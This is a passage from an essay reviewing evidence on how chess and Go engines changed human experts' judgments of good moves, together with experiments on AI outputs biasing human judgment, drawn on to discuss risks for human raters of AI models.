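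Chess computers were useful mostly as a substitute for human opponents. Players gained less from them in countries with many tournaments, and players with access entered fewer tournaments. But computers rarely made the careless mistakes that a tired person makes, so players who trained with them improved least at exploiting such mistakes, a skill that only human opponents could teach them. Gaessler and Piezunka counted an opponent's move as a blunder if it was among the worst tenth. A blunder raised the chance of winning by about 32 percentage points for players without access and about 30 for players with it. This difference is small, and some of it may arise because players who already win more often have less to gain from a blunder. Even in games with a blunder, players with access were still more likely to win.

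### Elite play from 1985 to 2021

Early chess computers were too weak to teach the world's best players anything. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, looked for when that changed. For each year from 1985 to 2021, they selected the 20 highest-rated players, the 20 best under 20 and the 20 best over 65. They then used Stockfish 16 to grade 11.6 million moves by these players and their opponents, leaving out fast games, the first ten moves of each game and everything after move 60.

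Bilalić and colleagues mainly measured accuracy, which compares each move with the engine's choice but allows for the state of the game, because losing two pawns' worth of advantage ruins a level position but may hardly matter to a player who is already winning easily. They also counted how often players chose exactly the engine's move. They then fitted statistical models to detect abrupt changes and estimate when each one happened.

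| Group | Quality of moves over time | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | Flat until the mid-to-late 1990s, rising until the early 2010s, then level; lower in 2020–21 | None in accuracy |
| Top 20 juniors | Rising from the start, with a jump in the late 1990s; lower in 2020–21 | About 1999 |
| Top 20 seniors | Uneven, then rising from the mid-2010s | Mid-2010s, with few games in the early years |

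The study's introduction mentions a second rise among the best players in the late 2010s, but the results show none. The juniors' jump is the only abrupt improvement that coincides with a new generation of engines. The seniors began to improve before the neural-network engines came out, and their apparent jump may only reflect better data.

As engines improved in the 1990s, young players also got powerful PCs, internet access and large databases of games. A talented teenager in Norway, a country with little chess history, no longer needed a good library or strong opponents nearby. Bilalić and colleagues call their evidence for the effect of engines in this period largely circumstantial. They report a correlation of 0.75 between the strength of the best available engine and the accuracy of the top 20 players, but both rose over most of the period, and so did the number of games that players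 could download.

The timing offers a little more evidence. On the rating list that Bilalić and colleagues use, the best commercial engine reached 2,712 points, about Garry Kasparov's rating in 1985, only in 2002, but the top players began to improve in the mid-to-late 1990s. If machines mostly help players weaker than themselves, as Gaessler and Piezunka found, engines explain the juniors' jump better than the top players' early gains, because the juniors were rated around 200 points lower. Those early gains may owe more to databases and the internet, or engines may already have been useful for checking tactics before they could beat the players who used them.

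The gains were also modest. The top 20 players matched the engine's choice only about 2 percentage points more often in 2010 than in the mid-1990s. An earlier study by Strittmatter and colleagues found a rise of over 8 points, but it covered only world champions and their opponents.

These gains are still better evidence of learning than a similar rise in Go would be. Players who improved between 1995 and 2010 had studied with older engines, whereas Stockfish 16 evaluates positions with a neural network. If they had mostly absorbed the older engines' mistakes, Stockfish 16 should have scored their play lower. It scored their play higher, so most of what they learned probably held up as engines changed. This check is only partly independent, because all strong engines penalize the same tactical oversights.

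For the late 2010s, the bias is in the opposite direction. Players were studying with neural-network engines, and Stockfish 16 belongs to the same generation, so copying alone should have raised their grades. Their grades did not rise, which is fairly strong evidence that the best players did not start copying engines wholesale in the middle of the game. It is weaker evidence about openings, where Go professionals gained most, because Bilalić and colleagues excluded the first ten moves. Chess players also had less left to learn. The best chess engines were already rated around 3,050 when the best humans were rated about 2,850, while Go players had no engine near their own level before AlphaGo. The pandemic and the spread of faster games may explain the drop in 2020 and 2021.

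Magnus Carlsen, world champion from 2013, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player in style. He began to give up pieces and pawns for long-term activity, and he went unbeaten in 125 slow games between July 2018 and October 2020. By the engine's grades, his play in 2018 and 2019 was among his best but slightly below his peak of 2012–13. His idea of a good move had apparently changed a great deal without making his moves measurably better. This is consistent with an imitative shift, but equally consistent with his having found a different style of about the same strength.

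### What players already copied from each other

Chess players copied each other's moves long before they had engines. After Vladimir Kramnik won the world championship in 2000 with the Berlin Defence, other players took it up. Identifying what engines added requires an estimate of how moves spread through ordinary imitation.

Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023), in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, built such an estimate from 3.45 million games played between 1971 and 2019. Their starting assumption is that players choose moves at random from the previous year's games, so a move with a 10% share one year should have about 10% the next. They then let each move $i$ have a weight $w_i$, which makes its expected share

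$$E[p_{i,t+1}] = \frac{w_i\,p_{i,t}}{\sum_j w_j\,p_{j,t}}, \qquad w_i = f_i(p_{i,t})\,e^{\beta_i \cdot y_{i,t}}$$

Here $p_{i,t}$ is the move's share in year $t$, and the function $f_i$ captures whether players favour the move more when it is rare or common. The vector $y_{i,t}$ contains the move's results among all players, its results among the top 50, and its share among the top 50. The coefficients $\beta_i$ measure how strongly players respond to each of these. If a move has a 10% share and a weight of 1.5 while every other move has a weight of 1, its expected share next year is 14.3%.

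Lappo and colleagues fitted this model to three positions and found a different pattern in each. After White opened with the queen's pawn, players favoured Black's two main replies by up to 1.9 percentage points more when those replies were less common. In the Caro–Kann Defence, an exchange of pawns became less popular as players lost games with it. In the Najdorf Sicilian, h3, a small pawn move at the edge of the board, became more popular after the top 50 players did well with it.

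Engines probably contributed to the spread of h3. Lappo and colleagues note that strong engines introduced many such edge-pawn moves, and that top players often have teams to analyse engine suggestions. But their model doesn't distinguish a player who copies a grandmaster's h3 from one who sees the grandmaster's game, checks the move at home and finds that an engine rates it highly. The model also has no variable for engines and uses the same coefficients for 1980 through 2019, so it cannot show whether players copied differently once they had engines.

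Engines can make agreement among experts weaker evidence that a move is good. A player who copied Kramnik's Berlin Defence had at least seen it work in a world championship. An engine can recommend a move that nobody has won with, and players who have never seen each other's games can adopt it in the same month. Their agreement looks like many separate judgments but may be one engine's judgment repeated. A developer who treats agreement between raters as a sign of reliable feedback could make the same mistake if the raters have all been reading the same model's outputs.

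Engines do not always make players more alike. Chess players tended to avoid popular moves in the queen's pawn opening, whereas an earlier study by Beheim and colleagues found that Go players favoured a popular first move. Lappo and colleagues suggest that engines explain the difference, because a chess player who enters a popular line faces an opponent who has prepared it thoroughly. Grandmasters also keep varied repertoires. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) analyses grandmaster games from 1984 to 2025 and finds that a player's most frequent opening with a given colour usually accounts for only 2% to 5% of games. Different players shared about 40% of the repeated opening sequences, partly because they had prepared with engines. These figures pool whole careers, so they cannot rule out some narrowing of the kind seen in Go's corner patterns.

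### How neural networks changed the evaluation of the King's Indian

Older engines calculated millions of continuations and scored the resulting positions by rules that programmers had written. They were very good at tactics but could miss an advantage that emerged only beyond the depth they calculated. AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, so players had to wait for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same principles and launched in 2018.

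The King's Indian Defence is one opening in which the old and new evaluations conflicted. Black lets White occupy the centre with pawns, then typically pushes pawns towards White's king. ChessBase India published a position in which Black has pushed a pawn to h3, giving check. Stockfish 10, an older type of engine, scored it −0.83, an advantage for Black of a bit less than a pawn. Fat Fritz, an engine with a neural network, scored it +2.02, a large advantage for White. Engines scale their scores differently, so the size of the gap means little, but these two gave the advantage to opposite sides.

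The example comes from a selection of especially startling disagreements, and ChessBase has a commercial interest in Fat Fritz, which it sells. In one test match, Fat Fritz beat Stockfish in this opening as both White and Black. This shows that it played the opening better than Stockfish, but not that White was winning from the published position.

Players changed their openings in response to the newer engines. In *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, Doknjas (2022) describes a game between the grandmasters Alexander Grischuk and Hikaru Nakamura in which older engines rated Black's position after the opening as satisfactory. Newer engines strongly favoured White, and Grischuk, playing White, trusted their evaluation. From 2019 onwards, White players also increasingly advanced the h-pawn against the Grünfeld Defence. The pawn takes squares away from Black's king but may win nothing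 for many moves, so an engine that relies on move-by-move calculation tends to undervalue the advance. Doknjas points out that the idea was old and that the newer engines only rated it more highly.

An expert who had learned from an older engine that Black was comfortable in such positions had learned the engine's error, and grading the expert with the same engine would not have revealed it. According to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), human players still sometimes questioned engine evaluations in closed or strategic positions, even though engines were already far stronger than they were. Neural networks later made the most difference in those kinds of positions. A developer who had dismissed raters for disagreeing with an engine that played better than they did would have dismissed some who were right.

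The newer evaluations were also open to revision. Leela Chess Zero had beaten Stockfish in one season of TCEC, a championship for engines, partly by slowly squeezing it in openings such as the French, the Benoni and the King's Indian. Stockfish won the next season's final 53.5–46.5. It still had no neural network, but its developers had improved it quickly, and by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler's account it defended much better against the squeezes. Some positions that had looked lost were apparently just hard for the previous version to defend. Stockfish's developers then added a neural network, and in his report for TCEC on the following final, Sadler noted that Stockfish played a "typical neural net" move against Leela.

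*Technology Shocks* reports that the big chess websites adopted the new Stockfish within months of its release in 2020. Players largely stopped asking whether its evaluation was right and tried to understand it instead. In 36 of the 38 months starting in October 2020, the draw rate was above its highest monthly level before the pandemic, and it stayed high after players returned to playing in person. Better opening play would produce more draws, but so would two players relying on the same evaluation to reach positions that both believe are equal.

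Players now have fewer chances to notice an engine's errors, because their opponents' ideas conflict with their own less often. ChessBase's *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (2/2)* describes clashes between old and new engine ideas as frequent in 2019 and 2020 but much rarer since, because both players usually arrive with ideas that modern engines approve. Modern engines still make errors, for example in fortresses, positions in which the weaker side has sealed off every way through and can hold a draw. *Diversifying AI* (2023) cites tests in which the best version of Leela failed to solve some fortresses even after a million simulations. A player who trusted its score could spend hours trying to win a drawn position.

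### Choosing moves that engines rank lower

Some grandmasters know which move the engine rates highest and deliberately play another. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion, the 18-year-old Indian grandmaster Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu answered a standard opening, the Ruy Lopez, with a move that engines had long rated inferior. TechSpot reported in 2026 that Peter Leko, a former championship challenger commentating on the game, had not seen the reply in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had no preparation for it and lost. In another game at the tournament, Nakamura chose a theoretically weaker and much less studied branch of a common opening, and drew.

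If both players have memorised the engine's best line, the player who follows it can expect a level position. A move the engine rates, say, a fifth of a pawn worse can be a better choice if the opponent has to find five difficult replies to exploit it. A grandmaster can predict a particular opponent's play better than the engine can. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) makes the related point that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people, who must find a precise sequence of good moves to realise an advantage.

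Players still rely on engines when they make such departures. Peter Doggers, who wrote *The Chess Revolution*, told Bloomberg that players now look for strange moves that the computer still rates as equal. They use the engine to rule out losing moves, then choose among the rest by how difficult they are for a human. This requires skills that players don't learn by following the engine's first choice. The German grandmaster Jan Gustafsson calls that habit "hitting spacebar", after the key that plays the engine's top move, and warns that players who rely on it can lose without understanding why once an opponent deviates.

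It is hard to tell how well the strategy works, because the reported games are a handful that journalists found interesting and nobody seems to have counted the surprises that failed. A surprise also loses its value once other players have studied it. The practice began before 2024. In 2022 the grandmaster Shakhriyar Mamedyarov pushed a pawn two squares on his third move at a leading tournament. According to the Lichess authors experience and spirit, Stockfish gave the move a poor score.

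These games show that an expert can know an engine's standard in detail without adopting it. They also complicate the statistical studies, because any measure based on the engine's best move would count a deliberate second choice, such as Praggnanandhaa's winning idea, as a small error and lower the player's accuracy score.

A rater could likewise recognise the answer a model favours and prefer another because she knows more about the people who will read it. But grandmasters have a strong incentive to keep the engine's standard separate from their own, because opponents who use the same engines will punish a predictable choice. Raters have no opponents, and if a developer pays or retains them according to how often they agree with each other or with an existing reward model, they have a reason to give the expected answer.

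## What players, teachers and commentators say about good moves

A player's move does not always show what she thinks of it. The grandmasters who surprised their opponents knew that an engine ranked their moves lower. A Go professional can play an engine's recommendation without believing in it, perhaps because she expects an opponent who studied the same engine to punish anything else. Raters supply judgments, so it matters for training whether experts changed their opinions as well as their moves. Evidence of their opinions comes from lessons, commentaries, interviews and forum posts, which are much less tidy than game records.

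### How the early 3-3 invasion became respectable

The objection to the 3-3 invasion in Go was to playing it early. Teachers never objected to the move itself, and the British Go Journal's *Invading At San-San* (1978) covered it as a basic technique, in lessons on when the invading stones survive. In the forum thread *When to defend against the 3-3 Invasion?* (2011), a fairly weak amateur complained that most opponents invaded too soon. Another amateur, bleep, wrote in *Invading the corner* (2012) of having always believed that the early invasion was a poor choice, and could not understand why a textbook recommended invading after the opponent had attacked an approaching stone. A player in *Line 3 v line 4 in the opening*, an undated forum exchange, gave the usual reason about territory and influence, and admitted having no idea when the balance between them might tip.

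These amateurs were repeating what books and stronger players had told them, but hindsight can't have influenced the posts from 2011 and 2012, which predate AlphaGo. Most accounts of what professionals thought were written later. An American Go E-Journal contributor wrote that a year earlier any strong player would have laughed at a weaker one who tried the move, and a teacher would have screamed. In *Go’s ‘SamSam’*, published in Asia Business Daily in January 2024, a columnist recalled that professionals had considered it petty, the choice of someone who clung to a bit of territory and had no larger ambitions. People who have just seen a dogma overturned may exaggerate how rigid it was, but the older posts are consistent with these accounts, and according to Lin only beginners had invaded under a lone 4-4 stone before AlphaGo did.

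The old reasoning was sound but incomplete. Resigning in Sente (2021), a Go strategy blog, explains that in the textbook sequence the invader takes the corner and keeps the initiative, but cannot get out of the corner. The opponent's wall includes a tiger's mouth, a formation of three stones that protects the wall's weak points and makes it hard for the invader to gain anything along the neighbouring side. The invader's last moves led the opponent to make that formation. Lin calls this a blind spot, because everyone who had learned the sequence played those moves automatically.

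Most of the change in early 2017 probably didn't involve a new standard. Players had always weighed territory against influence, and once AlphaGo showed them a sequence that gave away less influence, the same weights favoured the invasion. But some professionals went on to value the wall itself differently. At first, Lin reports, they let the opponent have it and then placed a stone to limit its reach. Li Zhe, a 6-dan professional, argued that the invasion's more useful effect is to take away the 4-4 stone's base, the room it needs to settle in the corner. The opponent then has to worry about the wall's safety. In a game that April, Li invaded at move 7, and by move 25 it was hard to say which side was attacking.

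Baker and Fan describe a similar reassessment in another corner pattern, the Magic Sword. AlphaGo took territory and let its opponent build a powerful wall in return, a trade most players would not have considered. It then played as though the wall were worth less than it looked. Kim Jiseok, a leading Korean professional, soon won a tournament game with the same line.

Li Zhe had to work out his explanation himself because, as Lin regrets, AlphaGo could communicate only by playing moves. Any expert can invent a reason for a move after a strong program has played it, and the old verdict had also come with a fluent reason. But Li's reason had a consequence that players could test. If the point was to take away the stone's base, they didn't need to wait as long as AlphaGo had in its games as Master, where its two early invasions came at moves 19 and 29. Li invaded at move 7 and Ke Jie at move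 6. For a while Ke used the invasion in nearly every official game, and he built up a winning streak. AlphaGo invaded early far more often in its later series of games, but Li and Ke had already moved in that direction before they had that series to copy.

Ke was the best player in the world and would have won many of his games with any opening, so the streak is only modest evidence that the move is good. It is better evidence that some professionals were reasoning about the idea rather than just copying a sequence.

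Engines can quantify the difference. An amateur used Elf, an engine released after these games, to review a game in which White's sixth move was a conventional approach to a corner. By Elf's estimate, the move was a serious mistake that lowered White's win rate by 11.5 percentage points compared with the 3-3 invasion. The figure is rough because engines differ in how steeply they convert an advantage into win rate. The effect is also much smaller in games between people. Judging by professional game records, 11.5 points in Elf's estimate would change a human player's real chance of winning by little more than 2 points.

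Human opinion of the invasion has ended up milder than Elf's evaluation. In May 2017, Lin described it as one more option beside the old approach moves, although some players were already claiming that the usual approach had been a mistake. The Asia Business Daily columnist calls it a playable move with its own advantages. The columnist says the change embarrassed many teachers who had forbidden the move, and that experienced players still find it unfamiliar, while younger ones use the old taboo to their advantage. This fits the records, in which younger players moved towards the engines fastest. Some older players may still think the invasion is bad, and others may accept it but not know the continuations well enough to play it.

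### Lee Sedol on art and answer keys

Lee Sedol has been talking about engines for ten years, and his statements don't all support the same conclusion. According to Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, he writes in his memoir that AlphaGo looked no better than an amateur when he reviewed its games five months before their match. Ten moves into the first game, he could tell that it was strong. AlphaGo had improved in between, so he was not simply correcting a bad judgment. Dean quotes him as saying that he had taken AlphaGo for a calculator of probabilities until move 37 of the second game convinced him it was creative. He spent more than 12 minutes on his reply to that move.

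Lee also acknowledges in the memoir that convention would have kept human players from thinking of some of AlphaGo's moves. Baker and Fan describe, for example, how AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line from the edge, where playing leads only to defeat according to a Go saying. They write that most players would have instantly rejected these moves as disgraceful. Players who follow a rule like that reject a move without considering it, so they never see the results that might show the rule to be wrong.

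Lee, who retired in 2019, is much gloomier about what engines did to the game. He told Michelle Kim, for a February 2026 feature in MIT Technology Review, that he had learned Go as an art and that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art. Matovic's *Article* (2026), a thread on a computer-chess forum, quotes the feature at length. Lee went further in an interview with the Korean reporter 연 (2026), *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다"...이세돌 교수*, saying that art has no right answers and should have none. He said he had wanted to advance the game and show other players a direction, but that this ambition made no sense once everyone had to understand and follow engines.

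Lee objects to what studying the engines' moves does to a player who wanted to find things out for himself, though he doesn't dispute that the moves are good. His account of the 2016 match suggests that he had never cared only about winning. He won the fourth game with a move intended to make AlphaGo miscalculate, one he would not have played against a human, and afterwards felt that he had cheated. He played the fifth game without trying to trick AlphaGo and lost. Go offers an unusually good check on whether a new standard wins more games, but winning more games would not be enough to show that the standard served the aims of a player like Lee.

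Lee was more cheerful in September 2026, on stage at an AI industry event in Seoul. 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, reports that he said professionals have begun to play a human kind of Go again after years of studying engines. Lee also said that Shin Jinseo is now so much stronger than him that he would need handicap stones in a game between them, and he credited the gap to the enormous progress of AI. This gives the engines too much credit, since Lee had been retired for seven years.

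The setting may explain part of the difference. Lee (2024), in *8 years later* on Google's own blog, described players using AlphaGo to look for new moves and ideas. The world champion Zhou Ruiyang's remark that AlphaGo "makes us feel more free" appeared on DeepMind's website shortly before an event DeepMind was promoting. A retired champion may also have reasons to prefer the game as it was when he dominated it. But Lee made the gloomy comment about right answers to 연's newspaper while it was publicising the same industry event at which he later sounded hopeful, so he does not simply change his views to suit his host. He can believe without contradiction that engines made professionals stronger and also took away his reason for being a professional.

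Zhou also said that everyone was now trying styles nobody had tried before. He may well have felt that in 2017, but his impression didn't predict how varied the games would be. Choi and colleagues found that within a few years four corner patterns accounted for more than a third of professional play.

Journalists also quote mostly stars who built their careers on engines, or a famous champion who quit because of them. They are less likely to quote a mid-ranked professional who found an engine moderately useful.

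### Adopting moves without being able to explain them

Shin Jinseo spends more than ten hours a day with engines, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. The newspaper reports that 37.5% of his moves match an engine's recommendation, against an average of 28.5%. In a game of average length, that is roughly 40 matching moves for Shin and 31 for the average player. Even Shin, the most engine-like professional in the world, departs from the engine's recommendation more often than he follows it.

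Match rates are easy to overinterpret. They depend on the engine, its settings and the part of the game. The average was higher, about 40%, in the openings graded for the 2023 study. Some matches are forced replies that any professional would have played in 1990, and players who depart from the engine's top choice sometimes pick a move it rates almost as highly. A match also doesn't show whether the player understood the move, remembered it or trusted it.

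Professional Go players are fairly open about not understanding the engine's moves. According to an MIT Technology Review feature reposted by Fanatical Futurist (2026), players now train to replicate those moves as closely as they can, even when the reasoning remains mysterious to them. One leading woman professional told Michelle Kim that the engine seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". She described learning from it as developing a gut feeling more than rationally thinking through each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, said that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind the moves. Lee estimates that a player who understands about three in ten of the moves an engine suggests can rank among the best.

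This is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems. Professionals relied on intuition long before engines existed, and a gut feeling formed on thousands of accurate examples may be accurate. The old verdict on the 3-3 invasion shows that players can explain a judgment clearly and still be wrong. But an explanation gives the conditions under which a move works. A player who knows that a move works because a wall has a weak point can notice when the weak point is missing. If she has only a feeling that the move is good, she may not be able to tell whether she is responding to the position or remembering that the engine rated the move highly.

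Engines have also freed some players from older authorities. In the feature, Michelle Kim reports that engines greatly improved training for women, who had long been underdogs in professional Go. A participant in the forum thread suggested this was because top students traditionally lived in a master's house, which was harder for women to arrange. One player told Kim that reviewing leading men's games with an engine had shown her that these men make mistakes and that their moves "aren't always brilliant". Her judgment had previously depended on the men's reputations, and the engine gave her a way to question them. She may now defer to the engine instead, but anyone can consult an engine at home about any move.

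It is less clear that engines have brought players closer in strength. According to the feature, engines have narrowed the gap by helping everyone perfect their openings, but Lee says the gap is widening between those who understand engines and those who don't. The game records give both views some support, because weaker professionals improved their opening grades more, while the strongest adopted the new corner patterns most. One participant in the forum thread also doubted that equal access to engines would produce equal results, since top players can probably memorise more in the same study time.

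### Recognising a good move and finding one

A player who sees the engine's move and thinks "of course" might never have found it by herself. For a good move $m$, two probabilities matter:

$$P(\text{approves } m \mid \text{shown } m) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{chooses } m \mid \text{not shown } m)$$

Seeing a move can raise the probability that a player approves of it almost to 1 within minutes, without changing the probability that the player would have chosen it. Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol is an extreme case. Almost no human would have chosen it, yet Lee admired it during the game, and today it is probably the most praised move in Go.

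Knowing the result makes it even easier to approve of a move. Hassabis writes that the stone proved decisive because, a hundred or so moves later, it was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. He may be right, but AlphaGo also won three other games of that match, and someone looking back from a win can usually find an early stone that turned out to be useful.

A Go teacher who reviews students' games compares players who study by simply agreeing with an engine's moves to mathematics students who can follow every line of a proof but can't start an unfamiliar exam question. Neither group notices the problem while the answer is in front of them. Players who use an engine mainly to find where the win rate suddenly dropped, and then look at what they should have played, seem especially likely to have this problem.

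An experienced amateur describes a more demanding way to study. An engine's move puzzles him because the opponent seems to have a strong reply, which the engine's predicted continuation doesn't include. He enters that move himself, follows the new line and sees that the reply fails because of one particular stone nearby. He has then learned a condition under which the engine's move works, and he can look for that stone in his next game. Studying this way requires enough skill to judge the engine's answers, which may be why professionals get more out of an engine than beginners do.

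Shin Jinseo's July 2026 match against KataGo gives some idea of what a player can do once his preparation no longer helps. He had not expected KataGo's third move in the first game at all, and he told reporters afterwards that everything he had prepared was gone within two moves and that he had even wanted to ask for a restart. According to 羊城晚报, he then played the opening without a mistake, although his lead was shrinking, and lost after a slight slip at move 90. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that he won the second game by 4.5 points, and *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that he won the third by 11.5. The second game lasted 290 moves, and even with a two-stone head start, Shin could not have held KataGo off for that long if he could only recognise good moves after someone else had pointed them out.

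Raters do little more than recognise good answers. This is reasonable, since people can often judge work they could not produce. But a rater's growing approval of a model's answers does not show that she has become better at the task, just as agreeing with the evaluation on the screen does not make a spectator a stronger player.

### When an engine's moves start to look natural

The most direct testimony about changed judgment comes from attempts to catch cheats. The same Go teacher began reviewing games for an online school in 2020 and noticed some students playing better than their teachers ever could. The teacher now estimates that about half of them had used an engine in at least one game, and one in ten did so regularly. Those who confessed often said they had got stuck on a difficult move and glanced at an engine already running on a second screen. Many felt the game was still their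 own work.

The teacher also noticed that people who investigated a suspicious game tended to underestimate the chance that a player had cheated. They usually checked the game with their own engine. The teacher thinks that this led them to accept the engine's assessment and conclude that its move was the natural one to play anyway.

These reviewers were trying to decide whether a human would have found the move. An ordinary engine evaluation shows how good a move is, but not how hard it is for a person to find, so looking at it should have changed their answer very little. If the teacher is right, they judged how easy the move was to find by how easy it was to recognise. This is a simple case of endogenous judgment, because the reviewers would have judged the same game differently with the engine closed, and the moves may have come from that engine or one much like it. A rater who asks a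 model to justify its answer before she grades it is in a similar position.

The evidence is anecdotal, and the teacher inferred the change without recording what reviewers thought before they opened the engine. Reviewers also had other reasons to be lenient. Accusing someone of cheating carried social risks, because friends of the accused would protest and organisers often backed down. Honest players had also absorbed many engine moves by 2020, especially in the opening, so some moves that would have been suspicious in 2015 had become natural. If the teacher overestimates cheating, reviewers with accurate estimates would look lenient by comparison. Reviewers could help separate these explanations by recording how surprising each move looks before and after they consult the engine.

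## Experiments on how seeing a model's output changes human judgment

Go and chess players decided for themselves when to study with engines, so researchers cannot use their records to fully separate the effect of the engines from that of everything else the players were doing. In an experiment, researchers choose who sees a model's output and can compare those people's judgments with those of people who didn't see it, or with their own earlier judgments. The experiments on this subject are somewhat less realistic, because most participants were members of the public working online, and most spent one session with a model rather than several years.

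### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In one experiment that did use experts, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best human chess players could learn ideas that only AlphaZero had used. They searched the program's neural network for concepts, meaning patterns in its internal activity that go with a particular way of playing. They kept a concept only if another program could learn it, which showed that it contained usable information, and if it was new to people. They judged whether it was new by comparing the features in AlphaZero's games with those in human games.

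Nobody had words for these concepts, so Schut and colleagues illustrated each one with puzzles. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied the puzzles for a fixed time, with part of AlphaZero's calculations as an explanation. When they then tried to apply what they had learned, all four solved more puzzles than they had before studying.

This tests learning better than asking players whether they approve of an engine's move, because the grandmasters had to find the moves themselves. But the correct answers came from AlphaZero, so a higher score means closer agreement with AlphaZero. Four people are also too few for a control group, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the kind of position in the puzzles. A short course of puzzles can't show an informed shift, which would require the grandmasters to use the concepts in their own games and win more often.

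### Learning from a biased program

In a simpler task, researchers can know the right answer without asking a machine. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. A person who judges $n$ sets has a bias of

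$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i - 0.5$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if she calls set $i$ sad and 0 if she calls it happy.

The first 50 participants called 53% of the sets of faces sad. Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on their 5,000 judgments, and the network called 65% of new sets sad. It exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the faces did little to predict the label, the network could improve its predictions by choosing the more common label more often. In an extreme test, the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", and it called every set sad. A reward model trained on inconsistent verdicts might exaggerate a small preference shared by raters in the same way.

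Another 50 people then judged 150 sets alone and 300 more with the network. For each of the 300, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. They switched in about a third of the cases where the network disagreed. Their first answers are more telling because they gave them before seeing the network's answer for that set. They called 49.9% of the sets sad when working alone and 56.3% when working with the network. The effect size, measured as Cohen's d (the average change divided by the spread in the data), was 0.84.

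The change was gradual. Participants called 50.7% of the first 50 sets with the network sad, and 61.4% of the last 50. By then they had moved about three-quarters of the way from their starting point to the network's rate. Only half the sets were sad, so they were learning a mistake.

People who saw another person's answers instead of the network's showed no such drift. Those human answers were less biased than the network's, so Glickman and Sharot tested two more groups, mislabeling the source of the answers. Participants who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person shifted by 3.9 percentage points, and those who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI shifted by 2.5. Both the answers and participants' beliefs about their source seem to matter. Raters generally know they are reading a model's work, and some may already think its answers are more reliable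 than their own.

A second experiment shows that people can learn accurate judgments in the same way. Participants watched moving dots and estimated the percentage going from left to right, then saw a program's estimate. Each of the 120 participants did 30 trials with each of three programs. One was always right, one overestimated by about 25 points, and one was right on average but noisy. With the biased program, participants' average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7 (d = 0.28). With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 (d = 0.32). Both effects grew in separate groups of 50 who used only one program for five blocks of trials. The biased program's users overestimated by 5 points, and the accurate program's users cut their error by 3.6 points.

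Participants committed to their own estimates first, so they could not copy the program's. They had changed how they read the dots. In the terms used for raters, the accurate program produced an informed shift and the biased program an imitative one. The researchers could distinguish the two because they knew how many dots were moving to the right.

Participants reported that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but both had influenced them about equally. When a developer asks raters whether a model has changed their judgment, the raters may therefore report mostly the changes they are glad of.

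The third experiment is closer to what raters do because participants saw examples of a model's output rather than its judgments. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, had shown white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, viewed some of these pictures for 1.5 seconds each, and then made the same kind of choice again. They picked a white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. The share fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%, in a control group that saw abstract patterns instead (d = 0.46 for the difference between the groups).

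Participants saw no AI pictures during the second round, so the effect lasted at least through that round. But they may have treated the earlier pictures as a hint about what the researchers wanted, or as information about real financial managers. Either would change their answers with little change in how they think about people in general.

Glickman and Sharot leave open how long these effects last. The dot experiment gives a rough indication because participants used the three programs in different orders, and about half had already used the biased program when they reached the accurate one. The average overestimate with the accurate program would have been about 1.6 points if the biased program's influence had carried over completely, and about 0.6 if none had. The actual average was 1.3 with the accurate program and 1.2 with the noisy one. These figures are compatible with anything from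 a small carry-over to a nearly complete one, and the next program's answers may also have been correcting the bias.

### Labelling with the model's suggestions in view

Companies that need labelled text often have a model suggest the labels and pay people to check them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how this affects subjective judgments. The study recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some workers saw only the excerpt. Others also saw labels suggested by a language model, shown as plain text, as text that disclosed the AI source, or as answers highlighted in advance.

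Five workers judged each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Without suggestions, the workers' labels included 40% of those GPT-4 would have suggested. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, their labels included 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the interface displayed the suggestions.

Developers also use human labels to grade models, and showing workers GPT-4's suggestions raised its grade considerably. Schroeder and colleagues graded it by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the labels people chose and adds few others. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the labels of unassisted workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen the model's suggestions.

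The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the community. Unassisted workers found only 4 excerpts in which speakers based decisions about vaccination on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19. The increase would have made this motive look like one of the more common ones instead of a rare one.

The workers may have been right to accept many of the suggestions. The labelling scheme had 20 detailed labels, people working alone often disagreed about them, and it is easy to overlook a label that applies. The workers who saw suggestions were probably not just clicking through. They spent no less time on each question than workers without suggestions, although part of that time went on an extra question about the suggestions, and they failed simple comprehension checks no more often.

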